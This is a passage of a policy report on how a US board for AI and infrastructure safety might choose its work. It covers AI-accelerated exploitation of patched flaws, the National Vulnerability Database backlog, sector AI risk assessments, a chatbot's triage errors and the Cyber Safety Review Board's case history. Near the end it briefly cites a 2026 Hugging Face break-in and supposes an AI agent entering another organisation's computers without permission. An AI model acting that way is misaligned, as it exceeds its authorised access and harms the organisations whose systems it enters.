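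Google's researchers found that attackers were mostly getting faster at exploiting flaws that were already public and fixed, and they did not see a surge in attacks on unknown flaws. When a company releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. The changed lines show where the flaw was, and an attacker can then write an exploit that works on any machine that doesn't yet have the patch. AI speeds up both the comparison and the writing. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups joined within a week.

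Defenders therefore have less time to install each patch and many more patches to install. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws by November 13. Another count was 97,664, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. Only 442 of the flaws came from Anthropic, so restricting one model has done little to slow the growth. VulnCheck also found that the share of published flaws that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, which means the number exploited roughly doubled along with the total.

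Rushing to patch systems also causes problems. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the White House in November that testing and installing fixes across connected systems can take weeks or months and disrupt essential services. That same week Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed the rush to patch for a series of failures at banks, technology companies and airlines. He said some systems did not restart properly after an upgrade and others could no longer pass work to each other. Of those three industries, only airlines were on Mittelsteadt's short list.

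So cyber risk is an even more likely source of harm than it was in 2024, but several agencies already work on it under the June 2026 order. A new board that followed Mittelsteadt's advice today would need a narrower job, such as finding out why hospitals and utilities take so long to install a fix. Mittelsteadt did not discuss break-ins that no attacker planned, like the one at Hugging Face, but the board would have to cover those too.

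### The National Vulnerability Database

Mittelsteadt's one example of a federal service that lacked resources, NIST's National Vulnerability Database, is a good one. The database takes in every entry from the public list of known software flaws, usually within an hour. Analysts then add details, including the flaw's severity and the exact products and versions it affects. Security software needs the product details in a standard format to work automatically, so a hospital's scanner may miss a flaw that has only a number and a short description.

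The analysts kept up until February 2024, when the contract that paid for their work lapsed. NIST hired a new team in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) showed that this was never realistic. NIST would have had to process about 6,200 flaws a month, but it has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

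The inspector general's findings partly support Mittelsteadt's call for more resources. CISA provided nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, and then stopped. But NIST had also known since July 2022 that its contractor could not compete for the renewal, and it had no strategic plan for the database. CISA meanwhile started a similar service without coordinating with NIST. The two agencies used the same contractor and duplicated each other's work at least 21,000 times. The inspector general thought one working day was a reasonable time to process flaws that attackers were known to be using, but NIST did not meet that standard for 34% of them.

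The 2024 board was in a good position to help with this because it advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, who was responsible for CISA and could have asked why the agency had withdrawn the money. Asking would not have required access to secret models or a new law.

NIST has since stopped trying to analyse every flaw. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST (2026) announced in April that it would still list every flaw but would add details only to those that met new criteria for widespread impact. It moved the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", so much of the backlog that Mittelsteadt warned about may never get the missing details. NIST made these changes even though its staff had processed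 nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

In May the inspector general expected more than 60,000 new flaws in 2026, but the public list had already passed that total by September. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-assisted research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four changes to the structure of the whole system.

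NIST's new policy and Mittelsteadt's advice on scope both give up full coverage to handle the important cases properly. NIST conceded that its criteria would miss some serious flaws, and it lets anyone request an analysis by email. A board with a short list of sectors could likewise let a bank or a cloud provider ask for its attention.

### Promoting AI and examining its risks

For his third step, Mittelsteadt wanted the board to study how AI could improve infrastructure. He gave the example of a 2019 Google project that predicted the output of wind turbines 36 hours ahead and, by his account, made them 20% more profitable. AI could also detect fallen power lines, predict when equipment needs repair, analyse water quality and defend networks. He thought the board should find out whether regulations or a lack of research were delaying such tools.

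The best reason to put this on a safety board's agenda is that delay can also cause harm. A fallen power line can start a fire, and a tool that finds it an hour sooner may prevent one. If a board counts only the harm that AI tools cause, it will tend to recommend waiting, even where the older method is more dangerous. Cantwell and Rounds made a similar case about cyber defence in their letter. They wanted the White House task force to speed up the development of AI tools that find flaws, test fixes and block attacks, and CISA to get banks, hospitals and utilities to adopt them sooner. Investigating failures also helps get useful tools adopted, because an engineer who knows why a forecasting tool fails in cold weather also knows what would make it fit for use.

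The history of nuclear power is a warning against having one agency both promote an industry and regulate its safety. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and also regulated the stations' safety. Critics came to believe that its regulators were too lenient with an industry the agency was trying to build up. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a different agency.

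Such a conflict can arise even when everyone is honest. If the head of an agency has to show Congress that the industry is growing, a safety finding that delays six reactors is bad news for the agency as well as the builders, and staff soon learn which findings are welcome.

The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is imperfect, because the commission issued licences and its leniency could put an unsafe reactor into operation, whereas the Homeland Security board could only give advice. But an advisory board depends on other people trusting its advice, and ten of this board's 22 members ran technology companies. If they had recommended removing a regulation that slowed the sale of AI to utilities, outsiders would have had good reason to wonder whether they were serving their companies.

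Separation also has a drawback, because a regulator held accountable only for accidents has little reason to care about the benefits of what it delays. Congress evidently thought this had happened with nuclear power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the technology's benefits, but it did not make the regulator responsible for promoting nuclear power again.

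AI boards could divide the work in much the same way. Mittelsteadt mostly asked for study, and a board can study a tool's benefits as well as its failures without taking responsibility for how many utilities buy it. If CISA ran the campaign for defensive AI that the senators want, a separate board could check whether the tools shorten the time to a working fix and whether they cause outages.

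## The 2024 sector risk assessments: deciding where AI deployment is most dangerous

Mittelsteadt chose his short list of sectors by judgement. President Biden's 2023 order had required risk assessments that could have given the board some evidence for such a choice. Every critical infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency that deals with its companies day to day, such as the Energy Department for energy or the Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals. Biden gave the nine lead agencies 90 days, until January 29, 2024, to assess how AI might endanger their sectors and how to reduce the danger, and to send the results to Homeland Security. They had to repeat the assessments every year.

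The agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector, and identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. Companies in these sectors mostly used AI to support work they had already partly automated, and expected to give it more complex tasks later. A board could have used these documents to compare the risks of AI in a power grid with those in a hospital, provided that the agencies had measured them in a comparable way.

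### What the auditors found

They had not. GAO (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, judged all 17 assessments against six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

| What an assessment should do | Fully done | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Explain its method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify the uses of AI | 17 | None |
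| Identify the risks, including how likely and how harmful they are | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | All 17 lacked a measure combining likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

The agencies listed uses and remedies but rarely measured anything. Only one assessment estimated how likely a harm was. Another mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping a network reliable without naming them. GAO withheld the names of the sectors because the information might be sensitive, so outsiders can't tell which agencies did better work.

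Sixteen of the 17 documents omit the same thing, most likely because of the template most of the agencies followed. Homeland Security issued it in late 2023, and it did not call for likelihood, the level of risk, or a match between risks and remedies. The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline. CISA officials added that AI was too new in these sectors for there to be much historical data.

The lack of data makes risks hard to estimate, but an agency can still give a range. If officials think the chance of some failure is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 a year, a board at least learns how unsure they are.

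### A recommendation two years late

GAO recommended that Homeland Security quickly correct its guidance and share it with all nine agencies. The department agreed and promised to finish by March 31, 2025. CISA had already issued a better template in August 2024, which had room for percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. CISA officials told GAO that the Homeland Security board's framework also covered the size of a harm but not its likelihood.

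The second round of assessments was due at the end of January 2025. By then Trump had rescinded Biden's order, and it is unclear whether the agencies completed the round.

In February 2026 GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a new completion date of March 31, 2027. Homeland Security said the administration had paused a 2024 presidential memorandum on protecting infrastructure while it reviewed federal policy. The department did not expect final instructions from that review until June 2026, and would then need more time to carry them out.

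NIST has meanwhile started a related project. In April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed a guide to trustworthy AI for infrastructure operators, based on NIST's existing risk framework. The guide would help an operator, such as a water company buying software, tell developers what a tool must do, including how it should behave when something goes wrong. But the project's stated aims do not include estimating how often tools fail, and NIST was still asking the public for examples of how infrastructure companies use AI, more than two years after nine agencies had compiled lists of them.

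### Three ways to rank the same risks

To see why the missing numbers matter, suppose a board is considering three AI deployments: a tool that controls part of a power grid, one that triages hospital patients, and one that blocks bank payments that look fraudulent. The harms include deaths and injuries, which federal agencies routinely convert into dollars when they weigh safety rules.

| Deployment | Chance of a serious failure in a year | Harm from one failure | Expected yearly harm | Share of harm a board could prevent | Harm prevented each year |
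|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid control | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | 30% | $3 million |
| Hospital triage | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Bank fraud screening | 90% | $100 million | $90 million | 5% | $4.5 million |

Ranking by expected harm puts the bank first, then the hospital, then the grid. Ranking by the worst case reverses that order, because one grid failure does 100 times as much harm as a failure at the bank. Ranking by how much harm the board's own work would prevent puts the hospital first, then the bank, then the grid. The bank drops to second because its managers and regulators already watch the tool closely, so the board could add little.

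An agency that records only the size of each harm can rank risks only by their worst case. The 2024 assessments would therefore have tended to steer a board towards the grid, whether or not that was the right priority.

The grid might deserve priority. If the chance of a grid failure were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the grid would come first in all three rankings.

Ranking risks by prevented harm is the most useful method for a board with a small staff, but it needs the most information. The board must know the likelihood and harm of each risk, which remedies reduce it, and by how much. GAO's sixth test covered the information about remedies, and no assessment fully met it.

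### Energy

Energy companies have used statistical models for many years. The latest federal guidance on newer kinds of AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

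The guidance sorts uses of AI by level, from sensors and valves at the bottom of an industrial site to office computers at the top. Predictive models are mostly used at the lower levels to balance loads, detect unusual readings and forecast when a machine will need repair. Companies mostly use language models in their offices, sometimes on data copied from the control network.

This separation may not last. The American Public Power Association relayed a white paper from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. NERC observed that control-room work requires more and more attention and abstract reasoning, and that many companies are considering AI in response. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents two such tools: eGridGPT, a generative model for the electric grid, and an alarm assistant, funded by the Energy Department,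 that runs on the operator's own computers.

These tools can fail without an attacker. A model may drift, losing accuracy as conditions move away from those in its training data. It may raise so many false alarms that it distracts operators or causes needless shutdowns. Operators who have relied on a tool for years may forget how to run the equipment by hand. Language models sometimes invent plausible but false information, so CISA and its partners concluded that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

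Their advice is voluntary, and its main point is to limit what an AI tool can access. Data should flow from the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. Operators should be able to switch AI features off, people should approve important actions, and every process that uses AI should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

Returning to manual control is hard. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) took the figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, that calls for more attention to resilience. The survey is a rough measure because it covered several industries and asked people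 to judge their own employers. Still, a board that examined a utility's AI tool should also ask the utility to demonstrate that it can operate without the tool for a long weekend.

CISA's guidance includes a fictional example of an operator assessing an AI tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets for success, such as 25% less downtime, but the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. It leaves out the worse error, in which the tool misses a generator that is about to fail. It also doesn't estimate how often early replacement would happen or what it would cost, a gap GAO had found in the sector risk assessments a year earlier.

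The Energy Department's 2024 assessment sorted AI risks into unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the AI software supply chain. The first three closely match CISA's categories. Hostile use has since become a practical problem. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agencies warned in August 2026 that unknown attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to probe Siemens industrial controllers in the United States. Companies use such controllers to run pumps and monitor processes in energy, water and agriculture.

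The department also listed AI's demand for electricity as a risk. A large data centre can use as much power as a city, and if it suddenly disconnects, the grid has far too much supply. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued its most serious kind of alert about such customers, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with a list of "Essential Actions" for the industry. If a board defined its subject strictly as deployment in the energy sector, it could miss two of the sector's most pressing AI problems, because neither the data centres nor the attackers would appear on a list of AI tools that utilities use.

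The energy sector already has strong reliability regulators. NERC drafts standards for the high-voltage grid, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. NERC plans to file new standards for large computing loads by the end of 2026, according to the *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas. A utility has to meet NERC's mandatory standards whether a person or an AI tool makes the decisions. The weak point is proving compliance, because auditors may be unable to reconstruct why an AI tool acted as it did. A board could help more by working out what records a control-room tool must keep than by writing more reliability rules.

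### Health care

Health care has far more public evidence of AI failures. Some of the AI is inside medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. De Boer's *AI Enters the Operating Room* puts the number of such devices at 1,357, about double an earlier count. Patients also ask chatbots for medical advice at home, often without a doctor seeing the answer.

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. A Johnson & Johnson unit added AI to it in 2021, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more reports, including 10 of injuries, according to Vice's summary of the investigation, *AI Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably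 a Bad Idea*. In many of these cases, the system had allegedly given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

The increase is alarming, but it does not prove that AI caused the injuries. Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautioned that the FDA's reports are incomplete. To calculate a failure rate, a board would also need the number of operations before and after AI was added. If surgeons used the system ten times as often afterward, more frequent use could account for most of the increase.

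Recalls give firmer evidence of a wider problem. Reuters reported that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale had linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of the device's authorisation. The number of early recalls suggests that the FDA's review often misses faults that appear soon after doctors start using a device. One reason may be that makers can often get authorisation by showing that a product resembles an older one, which may have contained no AI.

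*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test of a chatbot. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. Within weeks, the researchers had given it 60 written cases, each in 16 variations, and asked how urgently the patient needed care. Three doctors had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

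In 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when it should have sent them to the emergency department. This rate needs careful interpretation because the emergencies came from only two scenarios. The chatbot underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in only five of 32. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it did not make this mistake in any of 128 responses.

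The chatbot's asthma answers correctly identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble with breathing, but then wrongly dismissed the danger, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A test of medical knowledge would probably not have revealed this fault, because the chatbot had the relevant knowledge.

Its response to suicidal thoughts was also erratic. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when a patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case.

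*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small comparison from November 2025, found more favourable results. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker failed to send one of them straight to hospital. Neither study measured what happened to real patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the product only once, and later updates may have changed its behaviour.

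The FDA reviews a medical device according to its intended use, and states license the doctors who use it. A general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for diagnosis can escape this kind of review, even though people use it to decide whether to go to the hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested that such products may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. By the standard of the worked example, consumer triage is a promising subject for a board, since the harm could be frequent and no regulator is clearly responsible for it.

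The evidence also seems biased toward health care, where failures are easier to document than in energy. The FDA collects reports of device failures, and outside researchers can test a chatbot themselves, but they can't run 960 trials on a utility's control room. A board that went only by documented failures would choose health care almost every time, partly because of this bias.

### Uses or models

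The sector assessments rest on the view that risk depends more on how people use AI than on the model. The ChatGPT Health test provides good evidence for this. Adding laboratory results and other measurements raised the same model's accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. A nurse with test results would therefore get better advice from it, on average, than a patient at home without them. CISA's guidance relies on the same idea, since a language model can do much less damage summarising repair records in an office than deciding when to shut down a turbine.

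Regulating how AI is used also gives the work to people who understand the setting, which model testers may not. An FDA reviewer knows the consequences of missing a case of ketoacidosis, and a grid engineer knows how quickly a false reading can spread.

The main objection is that the same few developers supply models to every sector. A flaw in one of those models may turn up in a hospital, a bank and a power company in the same week.

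Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI has a 1% chance of causing a serious failure in each of the 16 sectors every year. If the failures are independent, the chance of all 16 happening in the same year is 0.01 to the 16th power, which is effectively zero. If a single flaw in a shared model causes all of them, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.16 a year in both cases, so adding up the 16 agencies' estimates would not reveal the difference, even if each agency estimated its own sector's risk perfectly.

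Simultaneous failures would harm the country much more than isolated ones. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can go to another, and a utility in trouble can borrow crews from its neighbours, but that help isn't available when everyone needs it at once.

Shared suppliers have already caused this kind of trouble in ordinary software. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted email, other workplace tools and the company's AI assistant around the world. Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, so the outage shows how widely a supplier's problem can spread, but not that a flaw in an AI model would spread the same way.

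The same flaw can cause harm in one deployment and not in another. The chatbot's tendency to explain away a warning sign may be specific to the health product, or it may come from the underlying model. If it comes from the model, an assistant that reads control-room alarms could also explain away a rising temperature. The harm would then depend on how the utility uses the assistant. A utility that lets it silence alarms could lose a transformer, but one that treats its output as one input among several might avoid any damage.

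The model determines how widely a flaw can appear, and its use determines how much damage the flaw does in each place. A board needs to know both, but it has a particular reason to look for shared flaws. A fault common to hospitals and control rooms could look like two unrelated local problems, because the FDA has no reason to examine control rooms and NERC has none to examine hospitals.

To find such faults, the board would first need to know which models essential services depend on. CISA already advises operators to make their suppliers disclose where they have embedded AI and where they host the models. If the lead agencies collected those disclosures in their next assessments, the board could see that, say, 11 sectors relied on one model. It could then ask for tests of that model under the conditions of a hospital ward and a control room, the kind of work the next proposals put first.

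## The Cyber Safety Review Board: choosing which incidents to investigate

The sector assessments tried to estimate failures before they happened. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the causes of computer security failures after they happened. It did this between 2022 and 2025, completing three reviews, and it is the closest the country has come to a working model for a board that investigates AI incidents. In January 2024, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the board's "expectations, outcomes, and enduring questions", published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). One of those questions was how the board chose its cases, a dispute that began with its first case.

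### How the board worked

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021 in Executive Order 14028, five months after the discovery of a Russian intrusion into federal agencies through software from the company SolarWinds. Homeland Security named the first 15 members in February 2022, all of whom kept their ordinary jobs. Eight were officials from the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the White House and Homeland Security. The other seven came from outside government and included employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, was chair, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair.

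The officials could bring in classified intelligence, and the company experts understood the technology. But the same few companies make most of the software that matters, so any large incident was likely to involve a member's employer, competitor or customer. Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran a policy institute, replaced Adkins as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review. The officials had a similar problem, because a thorough review might have to criticise CISA or the FBI.

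The board could not subpoena documents or witnesses. Homeland Security asked Congress for a limited subpoena power in 2023, but Congress did not grant it. Companies cooperated with all three reviews. They had some reason to, since the government is a large customer and a refusal could appear in a public report. Opponents of subpoenas worried that engineers who had spoken freely to a voluntary board would start speaking through lawyers. That is a real risk, but a voluntary board learns least from the companies with the most to hide and may never find out what it missed.

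Under Biden's order, a case could be opened in three ways. The Secretary of Homeland Security could convene the board whenever he thought it necessary, and the President could direct him to. The Secretary also had to convene it whenever the White House set up a "unified coordination group", a team of agencies that manages the response to a major cyber incident. Even this mandatory trigger depended on the White House first deciding to form such a group.

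The order took its broad definition of an incident from a 2016 directive by President Obama. The definition covers any event on a computer network, with or without an attacker, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data, and it can include an exploitable software flaw. To count as "significant", an incident had to be likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, among other interests. Dozens of events a year could arguably meet that test, so the definition did little to narrow the choice.

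### SolarWinds or Log4j

Biden had chosen the first incident himself. His order said that the initial review "shall relate to" the events that had prompted the White House to form a coordination group in December 2020, which meant the SolarWinds hack. Russian intelligence officers had hidden a back door in an update to SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, and the Russians then broke further into roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

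When Homeland Security launched the board nine months later, it announced that the first review would cover Log4j instead. Log4j is free software that other programs use to record what they do. In late 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that Log4j would follow instructions hidden in the text it was recording. An attacker could type a particular line into a chat box or login form. The program would record the line, contact the attacker's computer, and download and run whatever code it found there. Thousands of products contained Log4j, and many of their owners did not know it.

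Homeland Security said the board's review was changed from SolarWinds to Log4j because Log4j was an urgent, continuing problem that a growing number of attackers were exploiting, and because government and private researchers had already studied SolarWinds closely.

A good reason to choose Log4j was that nobody else was likely to investigate it. A volunteer team maintained the software, so no company had a duty to explain itself and no single victim had a reason to sue. Urgency was a weaker reason, because reviews are slow and rarely help with the emergency that prompted them. CISA was already running the emergency response, and the board did not publish its report until July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public.

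The board's report was useful. The board gathered information from about 80 organisations and traced the flaw to a feature that the volunteers had accepted in 2013. It found that organisations lost most of their time working out where they used Log4j, and one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but warned that nobody had good data because most victims had no duty to report. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for a decade or longer. The risk of relying on a shared component also applies to AI models that many sectors use.

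### What went unexamined

Criticism of the choice grew much stronger in 2024, when ProPublica published two investigations. The first, in June, was about Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee who said he had spent years warning the company about a weakness that Russian hackers later used in the SolarWinds campaign.

The weakness was in a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once and then use many services. The employer's server checks the password and issues a signed token. A cloud service such as email checks only that signature before letting the person in. Anyone who steals the signing key from the server can therefore make valid tokens for every employee, without a password or a code from a phone. The Russians entered victims' networks through the SolarWinds back door, and in some cases they then stole the key and used forged tokens to read email in Microsoft's cloud.

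Harris said he found the problem in 2016 and proposed a temporary fix that would have made logging in less convenient. ProPublica reported that Microsoft's security staff decided the problem did not count as a vulnerability they should fix, because an attacker had to control the server first, and that managers feared publicity would hurt the company's chance of winning a large government contract. Microsoft answered that protecting customers was its highest priority and that its staff had reviewed the issue several times. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had not exploited any vulnerability in a Microsoft product.

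In July 2024, ProPublica reported on the SolarWinds review that never took place, arguing that a full public account would have been very damaging to Microsoft because it could have shown what the company had known. One of the board's original members was a Microsoft lawyer. There is no public evidence that this affected the White House and Homeland Security's choice of Log4j, but a board that picked its cases more independently would not have faced questions about a conflict of interest.

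In the summer of 2023, Chinese hackers forged tokens to read officials' email in Microsoft's cloud. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote that a review of the earlier SolarWinds hack would probably have exposed Microsoft's poor handling of keys and might have prevented the 2023 attack.

The claim is plausible, because both attacks relied on stolen signing keys. But in 2020 the Russians took the keys from servers that customers ran themselves, while in 2023 the Chinese group used one of Microsoft's own. A review of the first attack would have addressed the weakness behind the second only if investigators had also asked how Microsoft protected its keys in general. Good investigators might well have asked that, and the board's later work on Microsoft suggests that its members would have, although they had two more years of experience by then.

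Officials were right that others had studied SolarWinds closely. Congress had held hearings, GAO had audited the federal response, and security companies had analyzed the back door. But no public study had established what Microsoft knew about the weakness or why it had not fixed it. The existence of earlier studies is a good reason to skip an incident only if someone has checked which questions they answered.

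### Lapsus$ and Microsoft

The board's next two cases were very different from Log4j and from each other.

| Review | Subject | Opened | Published | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j | A flaw in free software | February 2022 | July 2022 | 19 |
| Lapsus$ | A group of young criminals | December 2022 | August 2023 | 10 |
| Exchange Online | One company's cloud email service | August 2023 | April 2024 | 25 |

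Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung, Uber and other large companies in 2021 and 2022. They used little advanced technology. One method was to persuade or bribe a phone company's employee to move a victim's number to a different phone, so the hackers received the login codes sent by text message. Another was to send an employee repeated login requests until the person got tired and approved one.

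The Lapsus$ case showed that teenagers could get past the ordinary defences of companies with large security budgets, which an attack by an elite intelligence operation would not have shown. The case could easily have been left off a list of national priorities, because Lapsus$ mostly wanted money and attention and no foreign state was behind it. The board recommended that companies stop relying on text messages for login codes and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) make phone companies do more to prevent the theft of phone numbers. It also wanted Congress to consider funding programmes that steer young people away from cybercrime.

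The FCC adopted rules against this kind of fraud in November 2023, three months after the report. The agency had proposed them in 2021, so the board can claim to have added support for the rules but not to have originated them.

The Exchange Online review had the largest visible effect. In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. They used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired by 2021. The key should never have opened government accounts, but a separate error in Microsoft's software allowed it to. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed activity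 logs and had written its own alert. Customers without those logs had little chance of detecting the intrusion.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company published a theory in a post in September 2023 and later came to doubt it, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. People outside the company probably would not have learned this without an official inquiry.

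Microsoft accepted the findings. In May 2024 it expanded its security programme and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. In June its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company took responsibility for every issue in the report and was carrying out the 16 of its 25 recommendations that applied to Microsoft. It is hard to measure how much safer customers became. Russian hackers had also broken into Microsoft executives' email in the meantime, which gave the company another reason to act. One of the most useful changes, free access to more of the activity logs, came from a deal with CISA in July 2023, before the review opened.

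The board was part-time and had no power to compel anyone, but it got Microsoft to change how it pays its executives by choosing a case with one responsible company and publishing a blunt account of what went wrong. In the Log4j case, no single company was responsible, and the board's recommendations were spread across software developers, government agencies and universities. A new board that wants its recommendations carried out has a reason to prefer cases like Exchange Online, but that preference would lead it away from problems for which no single organization is responsible.

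### The unfinished Salt Typhoon review

The fourth case was Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers collected call records and reached some of the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The White House formed a coordination group in October 2024, so this time the Secretary had to convene the board. Members began work in December.

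On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in the same memo that dismissed the members of the department's AI board. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members had been working on their last investigation for about six weeks and left no public report on it.

Other agencies kept working on the problem. CISA and its partners had published advice for phone companies in December 2024, and the FBI continued to investigate the hackers. But the public did not get an account of how the hackers got in, which companies had neglected ordinary precautions, and whether the existing rules had failed. In September 2026, nearly two years after the hacks, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to have a group from government and industry write voluntary security practices for telecommunications (Starks,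 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). A finished review could have shown the group which practices would have kept the hackers out, and might have shown Congress whether voluntary ones were likely to be enough.

The way the board chose its cases and the way its last inquiry ended are separate problems, but both arose because the board depended entirely on the executive branch. Officials could replace its first case, decline to open others, and end the last one halfway through, without asking Congress or giving a detailed reason.

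### What the transportation board does not have to choose

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has much less freedom to choose, which helps protect it from political pressure. Federal law requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents as a class. Its regulations define an accident by its result, which must be a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft between the time people board intending to fly and the time they get off. If a plane from a politically connected manufacturer crashes, no official has to decide whether the crash merits an investigation, and none can choose a different crash instead.

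The law has similar classes for railways and pipelines, but highways are the exception. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, so the NTSB works with the states to select a small number of crashes, usually those from which it could learn something new. A duty to investigate every event in a class works when such events are rare or when most of them need little effort. The NTSB conducts only a short inquiry into a minor accident involving a small private plane, often relying on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the work at the site, and saves its large teams for airliners.

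The two boards also differ in independence. The NTSB was attached to the Transportation Department until 1974, when Congress separated them so that investigators would be free to criticise the department that regulates the industry. It has full-time investigators and can issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts to its investigations, much as company experts served on the cyber board, but they do not help decide the probable cause. When the NTSB makes a recommendation to the Transportation Department, the Secretary must reply within 90 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations carried no such requirement, so recipients could ignore them without replying.

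Such rules are easier to apply in aviation because a crash is hard to hide and airlines must report it immediately. A cyber intrusion can go unnoticed for months, so rules for AI would need to define a class of incidents clearly and require companies to report them.

Suppose Congress told a board to investigate every case in which an AI agent entered another organisation's computers without permission, and let it choose among all other incidents. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified immediately, regardless of whom it embarrassed. The weakness of this rule is that the number of cases could grow from a dozen in one year to several thousand in the next as more companies use agents. The board would then need a short form of inquiry like the one for small-plane accidents.

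### Two bills for a new board

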